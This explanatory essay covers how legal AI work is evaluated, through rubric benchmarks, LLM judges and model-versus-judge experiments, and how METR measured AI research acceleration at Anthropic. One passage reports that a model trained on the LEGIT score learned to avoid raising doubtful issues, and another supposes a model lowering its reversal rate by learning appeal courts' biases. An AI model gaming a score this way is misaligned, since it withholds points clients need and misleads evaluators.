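The most detailed checklists consist of yes-or-no criteria. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 12,337 of them, written by experts for 649 questions on Chinese law. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. One question asks which creditor gets paid first when a car's owner has mortgaged the car, then pledged it to somebody else, then failed to pay for a repair. One answer earned 26 points for putting the repairer first, the mortgage holder second and the holder of the pledge third, with the right reasons. It earned none for the criteria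 that required it to cite particular articles of the Civil Code. An LLM judge agreed with human experts on 79% of the criteria, a kappa of 0.59. When the judge and the experts ranked six models by their total scores, they put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order.

A Korean court has to rule on each issue the parties raise, so its judgment contains a ready-made checklist. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn about 24,000 judgments into lists of issues, a dataset called LEGIT. The model being tested reads the facts and predicts the ruling. It gets 5 points for the right final order. For each of the N issues in the judgment, it gets 2/N points for raising the issue and another 3/N for deciding it as the court did. A model that gets the order right, raises three of four issues and decides two of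 them correctly earns 5 + 3 × 2/4 + 2 × 3/4 = 8 points out of 10.

Two groups of lawyers scored the same 44 answers with these lists. Their agreement was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but also handles numerical scores. The stronger LLM judges agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. These judges were too lenient, often accepting a legal concept that only resembled the right one.

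*Legal Research Bench* (2026) also uses yes-or-no criteria, for research questions on American law. It compared three LLM judges with three attorneys on 341 criteria. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two lawyers scored bar exam answers separately for the facts, the cited articles and the analysis, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.74.

Other benchmarks grade the answer as a whole. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collected 340 law exams from the University of Zurich and had three LLM judges score each answer against the professor's own. It kept the lowest of the three scores, so that no model could benefit from scoring its own answers too high. *BenGER* (2026) scores German case solutions against a reference solution on ten general dimensions, from the correctness of the result to the language.

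| Study | What the graders scored | Lawyers with each other | LLM judges with lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Issues raised and decided | 0.87 (alpha) | 0.62–0.74 (alpha) |
| *Legal Research Bench* | Yes-or-no criteria | 0.64 (kappa) | 0.71–0.73 (kappa, against the majority) |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes-or-no criteria | Not reported | 0.59 (kappa) |
| *BenGER* | Whole solutions, ten dimensions | 0.63 (intraclass correlation) | 0.76 (correlation with the average grader) |
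| Fan and colleagues | Whole answers | 0.49 (weighted kappa) | Passed a test against three experts |
| Yang and colleagues | Rubric totals for similar texts | 0.44 | Not reported on this scale |

In the last two columns, the apparent lead of LLM judges over lawyers in *Legal Research Bench* and *BenGER* may come from how agreement is measured. Nagl warns that such comparisons are rarely like for like, because studies often score the judge against a majority or an average of several people but score the people against each other. Suppose three lawyers and an LLM judge are each right about a criterion 80% of the time, independently. Any two of the lawyers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The lawyers' majority is right 89.6% of the time, so the judge will agree with it 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74% of the time and appear better than the lawyers, although it is only as accurate as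 each of them.

The test in the LEXam study avoids this. It leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the LLM judge agrees with the remaining experts about as well as the omitted expert does. Passing is a modest achievement because the experts agree with each other at only 0.49.

### Whether an item is there, and how good the whole is

Lawyers tend to agree more when deciding whether an answer contains a particular thing than when judging how good the whole answer is. However, the statistics in the table aren't strictly comparable, and, as with the stories in the TTCW study, agreement is easier when the answers differ widely in quality.

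In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners graded the same 15 Thai bar exam answers using the official marking regulation and a model answer. They agreed more on the ten answers where the regulation made clear what to do (alpha = 0.75) than on the other five (alpha = −0.34), where they agreed less than chance would produce.

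All five were answers to a question about a company director who exceeds his authority. Three of them reached the right result but never named section 1023/1, the exception for outsiders acting in good faith, which decided the case. Everyone could see that the section was missing, but the regulation doesn't specify how much weight to give the omission. Two examiners gave these three answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2.

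Akarajaradwong and colleagues also asked 26 LLM judges to grade the same answers. On the disputed ones, 22 of the judges scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently adopted the third examiner's stricter reading. That reading is reasonable, since a lawyer who gets the right result without the decisive rule may have been lucky. An evaluator who measured only how well the LLM judges agreed with each other would have missed it.

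Lee and colleagues found a similar difference between item-by-item and overall grading with LLM judges. When the LLMs were given the court's entire judgment and asked for one overall score from 0 to 10, they agreed with each other less than when they went through the list of issues, although they had the same information.

Graders can also agree closely on a scale that barely separates one piece of work from another. *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026) studied legal propositions, which are short statements of a rule that a court decision establishes. Two experts checked 100 AI-written propositions for their required parts, then rated qualities such as conciseness and generality from 1 to 3. Their agreement was 0.96 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic the researchers preferred to kappa because nearly all the labels were the same. Only five propositions lacked a required part, and most ratings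 were 3.

An LLM judge, GPT-oss, agreed more closely with Xu and colleagues' experts when it followed the rubric (0.91 and 0.93) than when it gave an overall score straight away (0.85). Despite this excellent agreement, it failed to detect an improvement that the experts saw. The experts rated propositions from well-known cases clearly higher than those from recent ones, 2.66 against 2.35 on average, but GPT-oss's scores showed no significant difference. Two other models gave every proposition full marks.

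Checking items one by one can even miss fundamental errors. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an LLM judge graded three AI-written judgments with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis in hand. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examination committee had given them between 8 and 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. The judgments may well have contained most of the expected items, but one fatal mistake still makes a judgment useless to the parties.

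The items are no safer as a training target. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model on the LEGIT score, it got more rulings and issues right but raised fewer issues. They suspect that it learned to avoid doubtful points, which a client would usually want to hear about.

### Reasons to keep the rubric

Nagl considers comparison the strongest rival to rubrics for ranking answers by quality, but he prefers rubrics for grading exams. He works on rubric-based judges and says that this may have influenced his reading of the evidence. His main argument is that rubrics make examiners accountable. A student who fails can see from the rubric which criterion she lost marks on and argue that the examiner misapplied it. In Germany, examiners have to give the essential reasons for a grade. From a list of preferences, she would learn only that graders liked other scripts better, and her rank would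 change if a weaker group sat the exam next year.

Developers also want to know why a model does better or worse. A win rate of 45% shows that a model has become worse, while a rubric might show that it has started to miss filing deadlines. Chen and colleagues found, for instance, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first of 18 models on ethics and safety but only sixth overall.

A finished rubric is also cheap to reuse. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on 872 questions, roughly $177 each, because three experts worked on every one. Having an expert apply a finished rubric cost about $1.50 per question, and an LLM judge can apply it to the next model's answers without any lawyers. Comparisons require someone to make new judgements for every new model.

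That money also paid for rubrics that separate models. Chen and colleagues ran three versions of one model family, with 4 billion, 14 billion and 235 billion parameters, on every question. If a rubric didn't score the larger models higher, they looked for a defect and fixed it. They dropped questions that still didn't separate the models, which left 649 of 872. This makes the benchmark more sensitive, but it builds in the assumption that larger models give better answers, so it may have removed questions on which the small model really was just as good.

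Nobody screened the rubrics in Yang and colleagues' experiment in this way, and their three versions were much more alike than a weak and a strong model are. Student exams probably also differ more than those versions did. Nagl reports a study of 205 scripts from American law exams in which GPT-5's grades closely tracked the professors' when it used the professor's rubric. Comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric added nothing. Students miss different issues, so a rubric that lists the issues can distinguish stronger scripts from weaker ones.

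Leading models may be more like Claude's three versions. In Chen and colleagues' ranking, scores run from 6% to 75%, and the rubrics easily separate most pairs of models. But the top two, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, are 0.09 percentage points apart, with a 95% interval from −1.06 to 1.25. If one of them gives better advice, lawyers comparing answers of equal length would be more likely to notice than graders applying the 12,337 criteria.

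## Models and human judges deciding the same case

A court decision looks easier to score than a legal memo, because an appeal court either upholds a judgment or overturns it, and an evaluator who knew the right answer could mark the decision quickly. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School compared the decisions of language models and American federal judges in two cases that other researchers had already given to judges in experiments. In both cases the best-known model followed the law more consistently than the judges did, but whether it judged better remains an open question.

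### A war crimes appeal

The older experiment used a real appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to decide it. They varied the precedent, an earlier decision on the same point of law, so that it weakly supported one side or the other. They also made the defendant more or less sympathetic, in ways that had no legal bearing on the appeal. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions.

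The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the share who upheld the judgment differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would have the stronger effect. With only about 16 judges on each side of a comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a 20- or 30-point effect of precedent, but the effect of sympathy is too large to attribute to chance. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but none mentioned the defendant's character.

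*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 elite American law students on the same case. Precedent influenced the students but sympathy didn't, which was the opposite of how the judges reacted.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, it followed the precedent closely, and the defendant's character made no difference. Posner and Saran tried to make it decide more like the professional judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it outright to consider sympathy, but none of this worked. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) explain that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

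In an April 2026 lecture, Posner suggested that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The judges' silence about the defendant fits this explanation. But the failed prompts concern one model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about what later models could do with other instructions.

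### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In the other experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an ordinary lawsuit about a car accident. The judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, and the choice could determine whether the injured person's damages were capped.

Klerman and Spamann varied three facts: whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, where the accident happened, and where the court sat. They varied the court's location because states have different ways of choosing which law applies. Wyoming has a rule, under which the court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean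 the state where both parties lived.

There were four combinations, not counting sympathy. The last two columns of the table show how two imaginary judges would score if they ignored the court's instructions and always decided the same way.

| Court | Accident in | Both parties live in | Correct law | Always uses the law of the accident's location | Always uses Nebraska law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
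| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | Right | Wrong |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | Right | Right |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | Wrong | Right |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | Wrong | Wrong |

Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the case in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 applied the correct law every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50% each.

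A judge can score about 50% without guessing, as both imaginary judges in the table do. The real judges showed signs of both imaginary judges' habits. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to apply the law of the accident's location anyway, and that judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs. An earlier summary, *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2021), adds that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

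The experiment's designers also acknowledge a flaw. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, an article on the French site Developpez, explains that the rule always pointed to the accident's location and the standard always pointed to the parties' home. Judges followed the law more often under the rule, although the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, judges may have followed the rule because it was strict or because they found its answer sensible.

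As a benchmark, the car accident case shows very fast progress. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released about four months later, scored 100%. The case can't measure further improvement, because no later model can score higher. GPT-5's score may also be inflated, because Klerman and Spamann's study had been in print for three years and could have been in its training data.

### Good judge or good student

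Anyone who thinks judges should apply the law as they find it would consider GPT-5 the better judge. They would argue that people in the same position should get the same result, and that people can plan their affairs only if they can predict what a court will do. The war crimes appeal also supports this view. The judges never admitted that the defendant's character had influenced them, so his lawyer could not have challenged that influence the way a lawyer can challenge a precedent.

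Posner leans toward the opposite view. After pointing out that the models decide like law students, he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If experienced judges judge better than students and depart from strict rules more often, the departures may be part of what they do well, because they know when a rule would produce an injustice. On this view, GPT-5's 100% is a defect, and the rise from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 isn't progress in judging.

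Claude wrote the first draft of Posner and Saran's published summary of *Judge AI*, and the two professors edited it. The draft suggested that a strict model could be valuable where emotion might cloud a judge's decision. Posner and Saran added that they doubted there were many such cases.

The argument from experience is circular. Judges are certainly better than students at many things, such as running a trial, but that doesn't make every difference between them an improvement. A judge who last studied choice of law 30 years ago may have forgotten the modern standard. The car accident case gives some support to this, since falling back on an old rule looks more like habit than mercy. Choosing full compensation over a cap could reflect a considered view about fairness or a bias towards plaintiffs. And under South Dakota's standard, a judge who weighed the connections differently from Klerman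 and Spamann may still have followed the law.

More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose the law gives a fair answer in 90 of 100 cases and an unfair one in the other 10.

| Decision-maker | Cases decided according to law | Fair outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the law | 100 | 90 |
| Departs in the 10 unfair cases and, by mistake, in 5 others | 85 | 95 |
| Departs in 15 cases where the law was fair | 85 | 75 |

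The two judges who depart from the law get the same score for following it, although one is better than the strict model and the other is much worse. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a list of the 10 unfair cases, and drawing up that list requires a theory of what judges ought to do. Posner and Saran come close to making this point when they conclude that whether the model is a better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have failed to settle for centuries.

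The same decisions would be rated differently under different theories of good judging. In an abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues that any claim to improve judging presupposes an ideal of good judging. She takes hers from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, for whom a good judge knows the law but also uses imagination and emotion to understand the people in the case. By that ideal, GPT-4o's indifference to the defendant could mean that it missed something relevant. Smuha thinks that whether AI makes judging worse depends on how courts design and use it.

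Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) lists three kinds of case that Eric Alston and William Lehr say rules can't settle: situations the law didn't foresee, standards too imprecise to decide the case even when the facts are clear, and conflicts between values that have no common measure. Wyoming's rule involves none of these, so following it strictly seems right. South Dakota's standard may well be imprecise.

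An insurance dispute that Posner mentioned in his lecture is a better example of imprecision. A federal appeal judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models aren't yet fit for such work in judges' chambers. Whether or not they are right, evaluators have no answer key for scoring a model's response to the trampoline question.

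### Agreement with human judges

Evaluators could avoid the theoretical dispute by using human judges' decisions as the answer key. But in the car accident case, GPT-5 always followed the law and the judges did so 52% of the time, so GPT-5 agreed with a randomly chosen judge on the same version of the case only 52% of the time. To agree more often, it would have had to copy some of the judges' departures from the law. In the war crimes appeal, using elite law students' decisions instead of the judges' would also have produced the opposite answer key.

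*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compared the sentences that language models and 123 retired judges gave in two criminal cases. The models differed from each other much less than the judges did. The correct sentence was unknown, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model was closer to that average than the judges typically were, and the researchers took this as a sign that models can sentence more accurately.

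That inference works only if the models are very close to the average or the average is about right. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years. Their average is 4, and they miss it by 1.2 years on average. A model that gives 5 years misses it by only 1, so it is closer to the average than the judges typically are. But if the right sentence is 2 years, the model is wrong by 3 years, while the judges are wrong by an average of 2.

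The smaller spread is still useful because two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should get similar sentences, and the human judges didn't achieve that. However, a court system that used one model everywhere would repeat its mistakes in every court, with no stricter or milder rulings to expose them.

Some scholars reject even perfect agreement with human judges as a goal. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a model which accurately predicted a good judge's decision would do so through correlations in legal texts, which he considers undesirable in a judge. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* (*South Carolina Law Review*) questions the assumption that courts produce only outcomes and written reasons. These are objections to using AI judges, and an evaluator who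 only wants to know whether a model decides well can set them aside.

### Reversal on appeal

A judge's reversal rate is an imperfect measure of quality because it depends partly on who appeals. Researchers can find the rate in public records, and each reversal means that a higher court found the decision wrong. But normally only parties who lost, can afford to continue and expect to gain will appeal. Suppose one judge wrongly decides 100 commercial disputes, of which 60 are appealed and 30 are reversed. Another wrongly decides 200 small debt cases, but only 10 of the debtors appeal and 5 succeed. The second judge made twice as many mistakes but had a sixth as many reversals.

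Appeal courts usually accept the trial judge's view of the witnesses and look for errors of law, rather than deciding the whole case again. They can uphold a decision despite an error if the error made no difference to the result. But they may also reverse a judge who faithfully applied a precedent, if they have decided to abandon that precedent.

An appeal court's view is also a human judgement, with the same weaknesses. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment were deciding an appeal, and the defendant's character strongly affected whether they upheld the judgment. If the appeal courts reviewing a model's decisions are influenced in this way, the model could lower its reversal rate by learning what influences them.

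Human judges may already respond to the incentive to avoid reversal. *Judicial effort and the appeal system* (Feess and Sarel, 2015) models trial judges who care about correct decisions but also lose reputation when a higher court reverses them. In such a model, the reversal rate depends partly on how much effort judges put into avoiding reversal.

In October 2025, UNC School of Law held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as jurors. The fictional robbery case was modelled on a real one in which a judge convicted a juvenile and an appeal court upheld the conviction. All three models voted to acquit. The professor who designed the trial had been the defence lawyer in the real case, so he may have chosen one that he thought the courts got wrong. The outcome of one appeal proves little, and the failed appeal here doesn't show that the boy was guilty.

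### Winning the case

Winning is a poor test of a model that writes legal arguments, because a strong brief (the written argument a lawyer gives the court) can lose when the facts or the law are against the client. A lawyer who raises clients' chances from 5% to 15% has done excellent work but will still lose about 17 out of 20 such cases. Mediocre briefs can win most of a lawyer's cases if the lawyer accepts only easy ones.

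Results also depend on the court and the parties. The judges in the war crimes experiment read nearly the same legal arguments, but their decisions differed by 45 points between the two defendants. Real lawsuits show similar but smaller biases. TLB's *New Paper on Bias in Choice of Law*, a post on a cross-border litigation blog, describes Klerman's research on a large set of vehicle accident cases. He found some bias towards plaintiffs in federal and state courts, and some towards local residents in state courts only. A brief for a local client could therefore have a better chance in a state court than the same brief would in a federal one.

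Many disputes also settle, which leaves no winner to count, and a lawyer's best work may be persuading the other side to settle early.

Even with a perfect correction for all this, win rates couldn't show that legal argument as a whole has improved, because one side's win is the other side's loss. If both sides in every lawsuit started using a much better model, the average win rate would stay at 50%. Win rates could still show that one model is more persuasive than another at a given time.

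### Judgments written to an official rubric

Brazil tests would-be judges more directly, by requiring them to pass written examinations that include drafting full judgments. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 questions from eight of these examinations, held between 2023 and 2025. Fifty-eight require legal analysis, and 16 require a complete civil or criminal judgment. The examination boards had published scoring rubrics, with up to 10 points per question.

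Pires and colleagues had 23 models answer the questions and four LLM judges score the answers with the official rubrics. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 6.97, and Qwen3-8B had the lowest, 1.82. Complete civil judgments were the hardest, averaging 3.89 across all models. The best models in the test are now about a year old, so 6.97 is probably out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

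The four LLM judges ranked the models in almost the same order. Their agreement was 0.984 on Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. To calculate it for m judges and n models, one adds up the ranks that each model received. If S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

If four judges all rank three models in the same order, the rank totals are 4, 8 and 12, S is 32, and W = (12 × 32) / (16 × 24) = 1.

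This high agreement is less impressive because some models score almost four times as much as others. The confidence intervals of the top five models overlap, so other examinations might have ranked those five differently. All four LLM judges were also among the models ranked, although a check found no clear sign that they favoured their own answers.

Pires and colleagues also tested whether the LLM judges could recognise excellent work. They showed GPT-5.2 the official rubrics and had it answer all 74 questions. The LLM judges gave these answers an average of 9.957. This shows that an answer written to satisfy a rubric scores highly with LLM judges using the same rubric, but not that an experienced human judge would sign the judgment. No human examiner scored any of the models' answers, and Pires and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM judges could all favour formal or wordy text, or all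 miss a subtle legal error. In Nagl's Polish example, the LLM judge missed even fundamental errors.

Magis-Bench scores the whole written judgment, whereas Posner and Saran scored only the outcome. But its scores rely on the examination board's standard for a good judgment, so a model would normally lose points for departing from the expected answer, even for a good reason. Magis-Bench also doesn't vary the precedents or make a party more sympathetic, so its scores can't show what influences a model's decision.

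The questions also don't test fact-finding. Before applying the law, a trial judge may have to decide which witness is telling the truth. In one civil question, about a company that owes 200,000 reais in unpaid contributions to a national training service, the candidate gets a list of the government's five arguments, must address each of them, and may not add any facts.

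## Tracking AI research automation with an index of checkable tests

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. If that speeds up research, better models arrive sooner and can speed it up again, so governments and outside researchers want to know how far this AI research automation has gone. They can't easily score the research itself, because which of two research ideas is more promising is an open-ended question, like which of two legal briefs is better, and the answer may take months to emerge. Instead, they usually test the finished models to see whether new models are improving faster than before.

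METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to track AI research automation. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power and headcount, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the evidence that METR could publish comes from a capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

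### How an index combines benchmarks

A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because a model that gets 90% on an easy benchmark may be weaker than one that gets 40% on a hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes as a single general measure of AI capability, avoids this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark along with the capability of each model. The method comes from psychological testing. It assumes that

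expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the benchmark as the model's opponent. If a is 0.1, three imaginary models would get these scores:

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 130) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 150) |
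|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |

Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the scores. It can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they did take. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. GPT-5's index score went from 2.7 to 150 only because the scale changed.

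Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch AI's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in maths drives more of the rise at the top of Epoch AI's. Todd would watch Anthropic's version more closely, because he thinks coding agents matter most for automating AI research. That is a sensible choice for his purpose, but an index weighted towards coding is less informative about fiction or legal advice.

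### Reading an acceleration from the slope

To turn the index into a speed, an evaluator plots each model's score against its date and fits a line. The slope is the number of points gained per year. If the scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration is 19 / 10 = 1.9.

METR reports this ratio for Anthropic's models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It means Anthropic made as much progress in one year as would have taken about two years at the old pace.

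The result depends on which models go on the chart. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. These raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump, Claude Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. Including them also means that anyone repeating the exercise has to date old and new models in the same way. If the old models appear on the chart at their release and the new ones at the end of training, the line will look steeper than it should.

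The earlier slope affects the estimated acceleration just as much. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace in the example had been 13 points a year, the acceleration would be 19 / 13, or about 1.5.

A steeper line doesn't show what caused it either. Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration by fitting several kinds of curve to past results and checking which best predicted results it had held back. Three of its four measures had sped up, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models. A new training method therefore seems to have already produced the kind of acceleration that people now look for as a sign of automated research.

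### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR concluded with some confidence that Anthropic hadn't started increasing its training compute at a faster rate, which could otherwise have explained the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the acceleration is the extra 0.9 on top of the old speed of 1, AI use would account for about 0.7 and everything else for about 0.2. METR calls the 80% very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

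People still directed the work. Anthropic staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them and made few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

The overall judgement is less precise than the index. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3 or to 3, and gives several reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. It also limits the claim to well-specified tasks and is less certain about broader, vaguer ones.

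| Reasons the estimate may be too high | Reasons it may be too low |
|---|---|
| Causes other than AI contributed to Anthropic's research progress | Some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently |
| The index concentrates on verifiable tasks | Automating more research tasks could add further speed |
| Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow | The index has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects |

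The second reason in the left-hand column is the most relevant to writing and law. If developers can train models fastest where a program marks the answers, an index of such tasks will rise faster than the average of everything people want from AI. But the last reason in the right-hand column suggests the index could also understate improvement, because a model may gain only a few points and become much more useful, for instance by failing rarely enough that people stop checking every step.

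Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them relied on redacted material. It concedes that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

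The METR team had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, since research tends to get harder as the easy gains run out. It seems to have changed its mind because of what it saw. That is some reason to trust the conclusion, but it doesn't replace the data.

How the number is worded also matters. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the report's private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning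 threshold. An index with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether Anthropic's speed-up is above or below 2.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate. In informal internal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable unreleased model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain.

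METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into a gain for the company. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an older staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and pointed out that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

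An experiment from early 2025 shows how inaccurate self-reports can be. METR (2025) let experienced developers use AI tools on some tasks but not on others. The developers believed AI was making them faster, but the tasks with AI took 19% longer. Those tools are long out of date, and newer models probably do speed developers up, as METR (2026) found, although by then the trial's design had become less reliable. The 2025 result is still a good reason to be careful with self-reports.

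Even an honest twelvefold gain on some tasks is compatible with a doubling overall. If AI makes a share f of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / 12).

With f = 0.55, the result is 1 / (0.45 + 0.046), or about 2. If the gain on that share had been only sixfold, the overall speedup would have been 1.85, so employees could report twice the benefit while the company's overall speed barely increased. The remaining time might go to meetings or to waiting for an experiment to finish on a limited number of chips.

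A gain in speed can also be larger than the gain in value. Suppose a researcher used to make one chart a day by hand and now asks a model for twelve. She makes charts 12 times as fast, but if she only needed two of them, the other ten add almost nothing. If a survey asks how much more productive she has become, she could answer about her chart-making or about her research as a whole.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter question, based on one natural reading of the fourfold gain Anthropic reported from an earlier model. On that reading, the company would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. An employee who has to compare AI with working four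 times as fast at everything would probably give a lower number than one who thinks about the task AI speeds up most.

Counting output avoids self-reports but brings back the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain because it measures quantity over quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still thinks the figure is informative. He assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, and put the eightfold increase into several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful. In METR's tests of AI-written code, described earlier,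 one solution duplicated a function that the project already contained, which adds to the line count but makes the project worse.

### Whether the units are equal

Gregory Lewis objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units. "Twice as fast" makes sense for a car because every kilometre is the same length. But if one student goes from a D to a C and another from a B to an A, nobody can say that they improved by the same amount, even though each rose by one grade.

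The index does not fully solve this, because the size of a point depends on the formula that turns scores into points. In the table of imaginary models, a rise from 50% to 73% on the hard benchmark counts as 10 points, and so does a rise from 88% to 95% on the easy one. The second rise may require a much greater improvement if the last few questions on the easy benchmark are far harder than the others, or it may mean very little if the answer key for those questions contains errors.

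A different curve that fits the scores just as well would change the gaps between models. Lewis accepts that replacing one ordinary curve with another would probably change the broad picture little. He worries more that the method assumes the same curve shape for every benchmark. Designers choose new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, small improvements in models would raise scores a lot. The program is supposed to detect this and adjust *a*, but it can do this reliably only if the shared shape is right.

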